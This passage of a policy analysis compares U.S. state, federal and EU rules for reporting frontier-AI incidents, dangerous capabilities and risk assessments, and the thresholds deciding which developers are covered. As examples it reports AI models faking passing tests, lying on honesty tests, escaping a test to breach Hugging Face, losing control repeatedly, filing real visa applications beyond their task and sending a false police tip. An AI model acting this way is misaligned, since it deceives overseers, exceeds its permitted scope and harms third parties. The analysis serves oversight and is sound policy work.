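| D. AI research | Evidence that a model, "when unprompted", can materially accelerate or automate AI development | The developer must know or reasonably believe that the implications could be serious |
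| E. Weapons capabilities | Capabilities that could materially help people develop, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons | Must help people who would not otherwise have such capabilities, and be able to pose serious risks |
| F. Near misses | Events of the types above that were reasonably likely but did not happen | Only if the developer's safeguards played no part in preventing them |
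| G. Additions | Anything else the Secretary adds by regulation | Must relate to serious harm to national security or public safety |

Most of the model-behavior and weight-theft categories concern events, as do the FRONTIER Act's four triggers. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, three of those triggers require no harm. Moran's cyberattack and weapons categories go further because they apply even if nothing has happened outside the developer's laboratory. If a test showed that a model could guide a novice through making a nerve agent, the developer would have to report it even if no user had ever asked about nerve agents.

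The bill would not make the developer change such a model or delay its release. *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, from Rep. Nathaniel Moran's office, quotes supporter Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network as saying that the government needs "a reliable window" into dangerous capabilities and that the bill provides one without dictating how companies innovate.

The model-behavior category has no threshold for seriousness. A coding model that fakes a passing test is arguably deceiving its operator, so a literal reading would require a report within seven days for each such case. The bill directs the Secretary to minimize ambiguity and undue burden, but it is unclear how far a regulation could narrow such a broad statutory category.

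The AI-research category has the opposite problem. Developers usually ask their models to write code or run experiments, so most evidence of the models' AI-research abilities comes from prompted work. The words "when unprompted" might therefore exclude a model that completed an entire research project on request.

### Behavior that a test was designed to provoke

Developers deliberately provoke bad behavior in tests, and the bill excludes some of this behavior from the model-behavior category. The exclusion applies only if the behavior arose solely from an evaluation designed to elicit it, the model is not in production deployment, and the behavior does not indicate that the model would act similarly in deployment.

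The last condition is the hardest to apply. Evaluators run these tests largely to predict how a model will behave in use, so the results of a good test should rarely qualify for the exclusion. It would mainly cover contrived situations, such as when testers tell a model to pursue a goal at any cost and then give it the password to its own monitoring system. But the developer would initially decide which results were contrived, and would have an obvious incentive to include embarrassing ones.

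OpenAI would have had difficulty applying the exclusion to the Hugging Face breach because it had not designed its test to elicit an escape. The bill would therefore probably have required OpenAI to report the breach, even if it did not demonstrate a higher catastrophic risk.

The exclusion does not cover the cyberattack and weapons categories. This makes sense because a developer is most likely to discover that its model can help build a weapon by testing for that ability.

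### Harm avoided by luck

The near-miss clause applies when an incident or harm of a listed type was reasonably likely, would have posed a serious risk to national security or public safety, and was prevented only by circumstances unrelated to the developer's safeguards.

Suppose an employee accidentally puts a copy of a frontier model's weights in an online folder that anyone can open. Two hours later, the developer's monitoring software detects the folder and closes it, and the access logs show that nobody opened it. The developer does not have to report the incident. The near-miss clause does not apply because the developer's own safeguard prevented a theft, and the weight-theft category does not apply because nobody gained access or tried to.

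Now suppose the monitoring software misses the folder. A security researcher outside the company notices it and emails the developer without opening any files. A theft was reasonably likely, and only the researcher's honesty prevented it. If the theft would have posed a serious risk, the developer must report the episode within seven days.

The different results are defensible, because only the second case proves that the developer's monitoring failed. But luck also helped in the first, since nobody happened to find the folder during those two hours. A developer could argue that the second case was not pure luck if it had set up an email address for outside researchers. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from the federal standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA), recommends a channel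 for reports from outsiders. The argument would probably fail, because the bill lists "the conduct of a third party" as an example of luck.

A larger drawback is that Commerce would not learn how often the safeguards were needed. A nuclear plant must report an unexpected automatic shutdown even if the protection system worked. If a developer's software caught ten open folders in a year, Moran's clause would not require the developer to report any of them, even though officials would want to know why employees kept exposing the weights.

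The federal guidance defines near misses regardless of what prevented the incident. A "control near-miss" is an occurrence that did not become a control incident but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. In a control incident, an AI agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker instructed and that compromise limits on its task or human oversight of it, whether or not outsiders are affected. This definition is narrower than Moran's because it covers only what agents do, so an employee's mistake with a folder would not count.

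Hoefer applies it to an episode that Anthropic disclosed in October. Anthropic had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there. Hoefer thinks this looks like a control incident. The episode is harder to place in Moran's model-behavior category, because the website was live and public and the model may not have been trying to evade or deceive anyone.

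### Making the developer's own claims the trigger

Ortega, of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, proposes tying reports to a developer's own claims about its model rather than to a list of harms or behaviors. Before releasing a frontier model to the public, the developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not pose unacceptable risks to national security. Broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber threat, would rest on narrower claims, each supported by evidence. If the developer later discovered an event that weakened any of these claims, it would have to report the event within 24 hours.

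For example, a developer might claim that its model cannot meaningfully help a technically skilled person with no cybersecurity expertise to intercept communications at critical infrastructure. If the developer then discovers that the model is guiding someone through such an attack on an electricity substation, the claim is plainly in doubt and the developer must report this, whether or not the attack has succeeded.

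Ortega argues that this trigger is easier to apply than the OECD's definition of a hazard, under which staff must decide whether an event "could plausibly" lead to serious harm. If a model helps someone attack a water treatment plant, a response team with no expert on water systems might be unable to make that judgement. If the developer has stated what its model cannot do, the team can compare the event with that statement. The trigger would also adapt to each model, whereas a statutory list may become outdated.

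Ortega acknowledges that developers would have an incentive to make as few claims as possible. A device manufacturer whose label promises little has a similar advantage. The proposed remedy is for a government agency to review each case before release and insist on at least some broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. This would prevent developers from claiming almost nothing, but it would bring back much of the vagueness the proposal was meant to remove. Staff would have to decide whether an event made a risk "unacceptable", which is no easier than deciding what the event could plausibly lead to.

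The proposal also does not specify how much evidence is enough to weaken a claim. This is a serious gap for models that are capable of an attack but have safeguards against helping with one. Ortega gives the example of a developer that bases its case on the model's resistance to jailbreaks, which are inputs that get around a model's safeguards. Every successful jailbreak is some evidence against that claim. If the developer had to report all of them, an agency could receive many reports about minor tricks, but limiting reports to serious jailbreaks would require another test to distinguish them.

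The proposal covers only publicly deployed models, so it would not have applied to a breach that an unreleased model caused during a test. Ortega notes that developers could in principle also write national security cases for internal use of their models. Excluding internal use would be hard to justify after the summer of 2026.

### Voluntary channels

Frontier developers already share some of this information with each other. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) argues that voluntary channels are generally better suited than mandatory reports to precursors and less serious incidents, including near misses below a reporting threshold. The Forum is an industry body, and its members, which the brief lists as Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, would have to comply with any mandate.

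Besides the familiar worry about too many trivial reports, the Forum argues that companies will share less with one another if sharing can create a legal duty to report. Under Moran's bill, for example, if a company learned from a competitor that a jailbreak also worked on its own model and unlocked a dangerous capability, the seven-day reporting deadline would start. Restrictions on how reports are used could make this less alarming, but they would not remove the duty.

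Members of the Frontier Model Forum signed their sharing agreement in March 2025. It covers weaknesses in models, threats to them, and "capabilities of concern", such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Members already share the kind of information that Moran's bill would send to Commerce. But the Forum had tested the arrangement only among member companies and was still exploring how to share with governments. Its brief says the agreement has led to concrete safety improvements but doesn't describe any. In slides for a federal workshop two days later, the Forum stated that it was not involved in mandatory reporting.

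Some developers have also made promises to governments. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (November 2025) found no framework for reporting serious incidents at Google DeepMind, but listed a commitment to notify governments if a model crossed certain red lines. A company can revise such a commitment, and it also decides whether a model has crossed a red line. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) still described companies as deciding how, when and what to report after their models broke out of tests.

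Congress has considered a more formal voluntary system. In *Message Incoming*, Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) proposed a federal hub where developers could confidentially report dangerous capabilities as well as incidents, at an estimated cost of $10–25 million a year. They wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to run it because NIST works closely with companies but does not regulate them.

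Representatives Ross, Hurd and Beyer introduced a related bill, H.R. 9333, the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026), on June 18, 2026. The bill would require NIST to consult the cybersecurity agency, bring together companies, researchers and civil society groups to agree on definitions, and create a national database of AI flaws. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026) defines a flaw as conditions or behaviors that allow someone or something to violate a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. The definition requires neither harm nor malicious intent. NIST would also assess whether voluntary tracking of AI incidents was useful and worth its cost, and report to Congress within three years.

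The House Science Committee approved the bill without opposition. But by mid-September, none of the AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

H.R. 9333 would probably attract reports of ordinary flaws from researchers, who already have reasons to publish what they find, but it is less likely to attract a developer's most worrying discoveries. The bill doesn't guarantee companies confidentiality or offer them relief from penalties, which pilots may get by reporting to the voluntary aviation system. A national database is also a poor place for instructions on how to get an AI model's help with a biological weapon. The bill leaves the question of when to make a flaw public to later discussions.

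### The incentive not to look

Requiring developers to report dangerous capabilities only once they find them can reward developers for finding less. Two companies, for example, might have equally dangerous models. One spends months testing whether its model can help with biological weapons, discovers that it can, and has to report this to Commerce, which must then inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs. The other is less careful, runs a few easy tests, and reports nothing, so it looks safer to an outsider.

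Moran's bill covers what a developer "knows, or reasonably believes". This would probably apply to a company that ignored clear evidence, but not to one that never collected any. Consumer-product law treats a company as knowing what a diligent investigation would have found. Ortega's proposal also does not specify how actively developers should look for incidents.

What developers find depends on how hard they look. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that after the Hugging Face breach, developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. An Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, but Anthropic did not detect it until late September. Neither example proves that a reporting duty would make a company test less. No American law yet requires reports of capabilities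 in this way, so nobody knows how strong the incentive to test less would be. Developers also have other reasons to test, including fear of causing a disaster.

Requiring every covered developer to run the same tests for biological and cyber capabilities would weaken the incentive to skip them. The FRONTIER Act could be used to impose such duties. According to Rep. Trahan's office's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), a new Commerce official would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks and rules for licensing independent verifiers. An earlier draft of the federal legislation would have had licensed auditors look for critical safety incidents and required developers to report potential hazards the auditors found, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Industry critics called that auditing regime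 aggressive.

Required tests are useful but incomplete. Their results depend on how the tester runs them, including how many attempts the model gets, what tools it can use, and whether the tester has removed its safeguards. A company that wanted a reassuring result could run every required test but make little effort to bring out dangerous capabilities. Auditors could catch some of this by repeating the tests.

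Minimum duties also don't cover dangers that are not yet on the list. A developer that has completed the required tests still risks having to report something if it runs another. Regulators would need to update the list often, and a rule like the one for consumer products could penalize a company for ignoring an obvious warning sign, even if no test covered it.

### How much help is "material"

A developer that searches thoroughly for dangerous capabilities must still decide whether a capability could "materially" help an attacker. Moran's bill uses the word in its cyberattack, research and weapons categories but does not define it. The Secretary would have to issue guidelines within 180 days of the bill becoming law.

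A human uplift study is one way to measure how much a model would help an attacker. Researchers give novices a task that resembles part of an attack, let some of them use the model, and compare their results with the others' results. Suppose 15 of 100 people succeed with the model and 10 of 100 succeed without it. The difference is 5 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 9 points either way, so the model might have given no help or more than doubled the success rate. With 1,000 people in each group and the same success rates, the margin would shrink to about 3 points, and the researchers could be fairly confident that the model had helped. Recruiting 2,000 people for every new model would be slow and expensive.

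A statistically significant difference is not necessarily material. An extra 5 percentage points would mean, on average, one more success for every 20 people who tried, which might be tolerable for minor hacking but not for a biological weapon. The researchers also cannot ask volunteers to make a real pathogen, so they have to use a harmless substitute and estimate how well the results carry over.

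What a model is compared with may matter even more. The weapons category covers help for people who "would not otherwise possess" the capability. If a rival's model already offers the same help, a developer could argue that its own model adds nothing. Every company after the first could argue this, even though each additional model gives an attacker another way around the safeguards. Comparing the model with a search engine would avoid this problem, but it would also make developers report abilities that had been common for years.

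Commerce could name a test and require developers to report when a model scores above a fixed threshold. Developers would know when they had to report, but they would also know which score to stay below, and a test suitable for one generation of models might be too easy for the next. Alternatively, developers could submit their results, along with the comparison they used, and officials could decide what is material. Officials would then need their own view of how much extra help is too much, and neither Moran's bill nor Ortega's proposal gives a figure.

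## Scheduled reports on models and their risks

A developer files an incident or capability report only if it notices something and decides that it matters, whereas scheduled reports come due regardless. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to produce a public safety framework, a public transparency report for each new model, and a confidential summary of risks from internal use. Developers that have signed the EU's Code of Practice must also give regulators a much longer document called a model report.

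### The safety framework

A safety framework sets out a company's procedures for finding and reducing catastrophic risks from its models. Under the text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a large frontier developer must publish one, follow it, and describe in it how the company approaches ten matters:

- using national, international and industry standards
- setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk
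- applying safeguards when a model reaches those thresholds
- reviewing assessments and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
- using outsiders to assess risks and safeguards
- updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new transparency report
- protecting unreleased model weights
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
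- making sure that staff carry out these procedures
- managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight

The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The developer does not need the state's approval, so it can weaken its framework as long as it explains why.

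The FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House bill, has a similar list but no separate entry for managing risks from internal use. Developers would still have to explain how they decide whether to use a model internally.

### What developers publish at release

A transparency report is due no later than the release of a new or substantially modified frontier model. The table lists everything that SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act require in the report.

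| Field | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's website | All frontier developers | Not listed |
| A way for people to contact the developer | All frontier developers | Yes |
| Release date | All frontier developers | Yes |
| Languages supported | All frontier developers | Yes |
| Types of output, such as text or images | All frontier developers | Yes |
| Intended uses | All frontier developers | Yes |
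| General restrictions or conditions on use | All frontier developers | Yes |
| Any substantial modification | Not listed | Yes |
| Assessments of catastrophic risk under the framework | Large developers, in summary | Yes |
| Results of those assessments | Large developers, in summary | Yes |
| Extent of outside evaluators' involvement | Large developers, in summary | Yes |
| Other steps taken under the framework | Large developers, in summary | Yes |

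Most of these fields contain the kind of information found on a product's packaging. Readers could learn much about danger only from the last four, and SB 53 does not specify how detailed the summaries must be. A developer can include them in a system card, the technical document that AI companies usually publish with a new model. The FRONTIER Act would also require a machine-readable format, which could make it easier to check claims and compare models.

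Much depends on whether a changed model counts as "substantially modified". Under SB 53, large developers describe their own test in their frameworks, whereas the FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department write the criteria. One dispute concerns Google's AI model Gemini. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a February 12, 2026 update to the model's Deep Think mode, which scored 84.6% on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%.

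Google had promised new evaluations for any material increase in performance. It told the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog for which Gallagher writes, that Deep Think ran on the older model and that the existing evaluations applied. It later said it had also done further safety tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. If so, the public had used the new model for seven days before Google published a report on it.

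### Summaries of risks from internal use

A transparency report is not due until outsiders get access to a model. For internal use, SB 53 relies on summaries of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk, which large developers send to Cal OES every three months or on another reasonable schedule they specify in writing. The agency accepts these summaries through the same portal as incident reports, according to its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

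The statute lists no fields for the summary. It also does not require Cal OES to approve an alternative schedule or review the summaries, although the agency must review developers' incident reports. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would have to agree to any alternative schedule and review every summary.

The words "any assessment" weaken the requirement, because a developer that assessed nothing during a quarter could argue that it had nothing to summarize. Its framework must describe how it assesses risks from internal use, but the developer decides how often to assess them. The FRONTIER Act's wording, "an assessment", more clearly implies that one must exist.

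An earlier version of SB 53 would have made the assessments public. The legislature moved them to the confidential channel as one of several changes to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Secrecy makes sense because a detailed account of how an unreleased model might escape its controls could help attackers. But it also prevents outside researchers from checking the company's reasoning, so the usefulness of the summaries depends on how well the state can understand them.

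### The EU's model report

The Code of Practice (European Commission, 2025) requires much more detail. Developers must give the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, a model report that describes the model's design, training, abilities and expected uses, and includes all evaluation results relevant to severe risks. The report must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The samples let officials see what the model did instead of relying on a score.

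The developer must also explain in detail why the model's risks are acceptable, and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. If one of those conditions occurs, or a serious incident or near miss materially undermines the justification, the developer must update the report. This requirement is similar to Ortega's proposal to base reporting on a developer's own claims, except that the Code allows a "reasonable" time for the update instead of the 24 hours Ortega proposes.

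The full report is due by the time the developer puts the model on the EU market. The AI Office can accept it up to 15 business days late if the developer has already sent an interim report with the justification and the office believes the developer is acting in good faith. Developers must then update the reports on their most capable marketed models at least every six months. They can skip an update if, for example, the model has not changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month.

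### What developers may remove

SB 53 lets developers redact published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it. They must keep the full version for five years but do not have to send it to the state.

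The FRONTIER Act would require developers to give the Commerce Department an unredacted copy of the report. This is a clear improvement, because officials could check whether a company had labeled an embarrassing test result a "trade secret". The bill would also allow redactions to protect "risk-prevention mechanisms". Developers need some protection like this, since a full description of a safeguard can help people defeat it. But safeguards are one of the report's main subjects, and a company could use the exception to remove most of what it wrote about them.

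The bill also lets a developer postpone publication if it supplies a model to a customer under confidentiality obligations for security reasons. The developer must still send the report to the Commerce Department by the time the customer gets access, and publish the report once it releases the model more widely.

Under the EU Code, the AI Office receives unredacted model reports, except where national security laws require redactions. The public gets only a summary, and only when one is necessary to assess or reduce severe risks. EU officials may therefore know far more than Californian officials about the same model, but the European public sees little of the additional information.

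### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

SB 53 requires large developers to set thresholds for dangerous capabilities but does not set any itself. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that developers need only state "whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks. A company with a high tolerance for risk could comply by describing its procedures honestly and following them. However, Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) point out in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* that the methods a company chooses become legally binding.

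Signatories to the EU Code also choose their own criteria for acceptable risk, but must defend the result to the AI Office. The FRONTIER Act comes closest to setting a standard. A licensed outside organization would assess whether the largest developers' safeguards were enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both.

That test could be very permissive. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of contributing to a disaster that costs $500 billion. The expected loss is $500 million a year, so on a simple reading any model with larger expected benefits would pass. The people harmed by the disaster might not be the ones who benefit from the model. Nobody can calculate the 1 in 1,000 with any confidence, either. In a critique of another proposed federal framework, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026)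 notes that there are no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control, or even cyber and weapons capabilities.

That lack of agreement is also the best argument for SB 53's approach. Gallagher cites the policy analyst Dean Ball, who considers the law's flexibility arguably a strength because the technology changes too fast for officials to define the best standards. Politics probably influenced the law too, since CSIS found that modest state bills matching industry practice passed while stricter ones failed.

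Gallagher replies that groups other than legislators and companies could write the standards. In American accounting, an expert nonprofit writes them and a federal regulator oversees the nonprofit. This approach is promising, but accountants have had decades to agree on what to measure. A similar body for AI would have to develop many of the measurements as well as the limits.

### Permission before sale

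Medical device law requires FDA review before high-risk and most medium-risk devices are sold. A high-risk device, such as a replacement heart valve, needs approval, which requires scientific evidence that the device is reasonably safe and effective. Most medium-risk devices need clearance, for which the manufacturer usually has to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. FDA staff review the evidence and can refuse approval or clearance. Reports of malfunctions and injuries after a sale are an additional check.

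By contrast, a company can start selling a ladder without sending the CPSC anything. Cars fall in between. The government sets safety standards and manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet them, but no federal agency has to approve a new car model's safety before it goes on sale.

SB 53 is closer to the rules for ladders than to those for heart valves, which need government approval before sale. A developer must publish a report, but it can release its model without waiting for a response, and the law gives no agency the power to reject the report and block the release. Carmakers certify that their cars meet government standards, but AI developers have no equivalent standard to certify against. The EU Code gives officials much better evidence, but it does not require their approval before release either.

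One part of the Code does resemble FDA device clearance. A developer can reduce some of its work by showing that a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The FDA decides whether two devices are equivalent, but under the Code, the developer makes the comparison and gives its reasons to the AI Office.

Copying device approval in full would be difficult without agreed tests, and a review lasting several months could take up much of a model's commercial life. A review required only before sale would also come too late to address risks during testing. Device law partly avoids this problem because a manufacturer generally needs the FDA's permission before it can test a risky unapproved device on patients. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to get permission before it switched off safeguards for its hacking tests.

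### The Midas Project's allegation against OpenAI

In September 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). The dispute is a test of how far a company's own framework binds it.

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to comply with SB 53 and the EU Code. It covers four types of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Midas Project argues that OpenAI committed to giving each new model a risk tier from one to three for each type. The system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September did not include these tiers.

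OpenAI had instead published evaluations under its older Preparedness Framework, which placed Astra in the highest category for cyber risk. But according to the Midas Project, that framework includes no assessment of loss of control, the danger that the Hugging Face breach had drawn attention to.

OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" in its compliance and that it shared its findings through system cards and safety frameworks. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explained how its practices aligned with regulatory requirements.

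OpenAI has a partial defense in the wording of the newer framework, so the missing labels alone may not be a violation. The company wrote that it uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable", described most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory, and defined no numbered tiers for harmful manipulation. It also promised to publish "details" of its assessments, but did not explicitly promise to publish a tier.

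The apparent lack of a loss-of-control assessment is harder to defend. OpenAI stated in the framework that it currently estimates the severity and probability of such risks. If it did this for Astra, SB 53 required it to publish a summary of the assessment and the results, because the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control. If it made no such estimate, it seems to have departed from its framework. OpenAI's best answer may be that other tests in the system card served the same purpose under a different name. A court might accept this, since SB 53 doesn't require particular headings.

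The two sides had already argued about another model, GPT-5.3-Codex, in February. The Midas Project said the model's high cyber rating should have triggered extra safeguards under the Preparedness Framework. As Fortune (2026) reported, OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also operate independently for long periods, and that it believed the model could not do this. It conceded that its wording was "ambiguous". Gallagher observes that no independent body exists to settle such disputes before a release, so in practice the company interprets its own rule.

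Precise commitments leave less room for interpretation and make it easier for outsiders to see when a company's actions conflict with them. In August 2025, before SB 53 took effect, xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test. A week later it released a coding model that had lied 71.9% of the time, and argued that the rule did not apply to coding models.

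SB 53 legally requires companies to follow their frameworks but does little to make them commit to anything demanding, so they have a reason to avoid such numbers. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate framework for legal compliance alongside its voluntary safety policy. Gallagher describes the legal document as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards. This is the reading of the Midas Project, an advocacy group.

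### Reporting by release or by calendar

A model's release is a sensible time for a report because the developer has finished the version that people will use, many more people are about to be exposed to it, and outsiders can soon compare the report with the model's behavior. But the developer may already have used the model internally for months.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, alleges that the company's models in development are "drastically more advanced" than those on the market. It also alleges that OpenAI omits or removes safeguards while training and experimenting with them. If these allegations are right, reporting only on released models misses some of the most dangerous uses of the most capable models.

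When a report is due only at a model's release, disclosure of the model's risks can be delayed, as OpenAI's Astra shows. In August, OpenAI announced that Astra might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, and that the company had paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security controls, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. OpenAI volunteered this information, since its transparency report was not due until it released Astra in September.

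Periodic reports can reveal such problems earlier. OpenAI had noticed irregular activity as early as May, so it could have reported this in an internal-use summary at the end of June, before the attack on Hugging Face in July. The summaries are confidential, so the public does not know whether OpenAI did.

However, if a developer starts using a model the day after it files a summary, the state may not learn about it for almost three months. If start dates are spread evenly, the average wait is about six and a half weeks. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, so a model could plausibly go from first internal use to public release between two summaries.

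Companies can also interpret "internal use" narrowly. OpenAI's framework covers internally deployed models only "in some cases", for the risk that they will get around oversight. A company might argue that a model being tested is not yet in use. The EU's six-monthly updates have a similar gap, since they apply only to models already on the market. The Code requires a general description of how the developer expects its future models to differ, but this does not replace a report on a model that employees are already using.

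A better rule would require a short report when a developer begins using a model extensively within the company. SB 53 already requires large developers to describe how they review risks before deciding on such use, so many of them should already have the material. The state would still need periodic reports, because a model's tools, permissions and behavior can change after the first review.

Those periodic reports would be more useful if they included counts of events, like the early-warning data that carmakers send NHTSA, as well as the developer's conclusions. According to the attorney general's complaint, OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Officials could have seen a pattern in quarterly counts even if OpenAI had considered each episode minor. Regulators would first have to specify which events to count, since companies that defined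 "loss of control" differently would report figures that can't be compared.

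## Which companies and models are covered

In California, only large frontier developers have to send summaries of the risks from internal use of their models to the state. A smaller company that uses an equally capable model in the same way does not have to. The difference comes from a coverage threshold, a level of computing power, revenue, spending or capability below which a law exempts a company or model from some or all of its duties.

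SB 53 includes criteria for judging such thresholds. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists what the department must consider when it reviews the law's definitions each year, including whether a company can tell before training a model that the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can check the answer. A threshold could meet all three of these criteria and still fail to cover dangerous models.

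### Computing power

California, New York and Illinois all set their threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 operations. CSIS traces the approach to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, of training data. A model with one trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of data would therefore need about 1.02 × 10^26 operations, just over the threshold.

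A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, so it can know in advance whether a compute threshold will cover the model. SB 53 also covers a company that has begun training a model and intends to use more than 10^26 operations. The figure is harder for outsiders to check, because developers often keep the size of their models and datasets secret. Companies that rent out computing power could help, since they know how much each customer uses. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, would have imposed duties on these companies, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act impose duties only on developers.

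A fixed compute threshold covers more companies as computing gets cheaper. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) calls this "scope creep". According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

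The threshold also misses models that are more capable than their training compute suggests. Better training methods can produce a more capable model with the same amount of computing power. A developer can also train a small model on a larger one's answers (distillation) and reproduce many of the larger model's abilities with less computing power. Some models do better if they reason for longer before answering, but the laws do not count computing power used after training.

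New York's original RAISE Act dealt with part of this problem. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, it covered certain models with capabilities similar to a larger model's if their computing costs exceeded $5 million. The amended act has no such clause.

The threshold applies to models as well as companies, so even the largest developers have some exempt models. The text of SB 53 in AGORA requires developers to report incidents involving their frontier models, but only encourages them to report incidents involving their smaller models.

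### Revenue and spending

The heavier duties in the three state laws apply only to frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. New York's law originally covered developers that had instead spent over $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the switch to revenue reduced the number of companies subject to the heavier duties.

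Revenue is simple to measure and gives a rough idea of whether a company can afford to comply. It is a poor measure of danger, because a developer can spend billions of dollars of investors' money before it sells anything. An affiliate's revenue counts only if one company controls the other or both have the same owner, so a start-up can raise money from a large technology company without counting that company's revenue. There can also be a long delay, since a developer that first passes $500 million in March 2027 does not become "large" until January 2028.

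The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, classifies developers by both revenue and spending. A company is a large frontier developer if it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the preceding 36 months. For a very large frontier developer, the thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion. Both tests include affiliates, and the calculation is repeated on the first day of each month, so a fast-growing company would enter a higher category much sooner than under state law.

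A spending test can identify an ambitious developer before it has customers, but outsiders can rarely check a private company's spending, and people can dispute which costs are "attributable" to AI. The bill counts money spent on security and evaluation, so hiring more safety testers could push a company just below $1 billion into the higher tier. This seems unlikely to discourage much testing, but excluding those costs would avoid the problem.

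### Capability

Of these tests, capability is the closest to lawmakers' concerns. The AI Incident Reporting Act, Representative Moran's bill in the U.S. House, would require the Secretary of Commerce to set "capability or other thresholds" and designate the models and developers they cover within 180 days of the bill becoming law. The Secretary would have to give particular weight to whether a model can engage in, or presents a significant risk of, the activities that the bill makes reportable.

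This approach could cover a small but dangerous model. But a developer may not know until after training whether its model exceeds a capability threshold, and the result depends on how thoroughly the developer tests the model. The word "other" would also let the Secretary avoid these difficulties by choosing a compute threshold.

Moran's bill also covers companies that substantially modify someone else's model, if the change makes the model meet a threshold. As drafted, though, this clause applies only to models that Commerce has already designated, so it leaves out a weaker model that becomes dangerous because of the change. Under SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer only if it uses, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations itself, so a firm that uses little computing power to remove the safeguards from a downloaded model has no duties.

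The EU uses both compute and capability to decide which models are covered. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", and developers of models in this category must report serious incidents. A developer can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate models below the threshold that do. This makes coverage less predictable than it would be under a fixed threshold, but it lets officials correct the status of individual models that the threshold misclassifies.

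### What each tier has to do

The table shows how each law or bill divides developers into tiers, and which reports and related duties apply to each tier. Developers in a higher tier also have the duties of the tiers below it.

| Law or bill | Tier | Test | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315 | Frontier developer | Model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Incident reports; basic transparency reports |
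| SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315 | Large frontier developer | Over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year | Safety framework; summaries of risk assessments, including for internal use; registration in New York and Illinois; yearly audits in Illinois from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | More than 10^25 operations (presumption), or designation | Serious-incident reports; risk assessment and reduction |
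| FRONTIER Act | Frontier developer | More than 10^26 operations | Incident reports; transparency reports |
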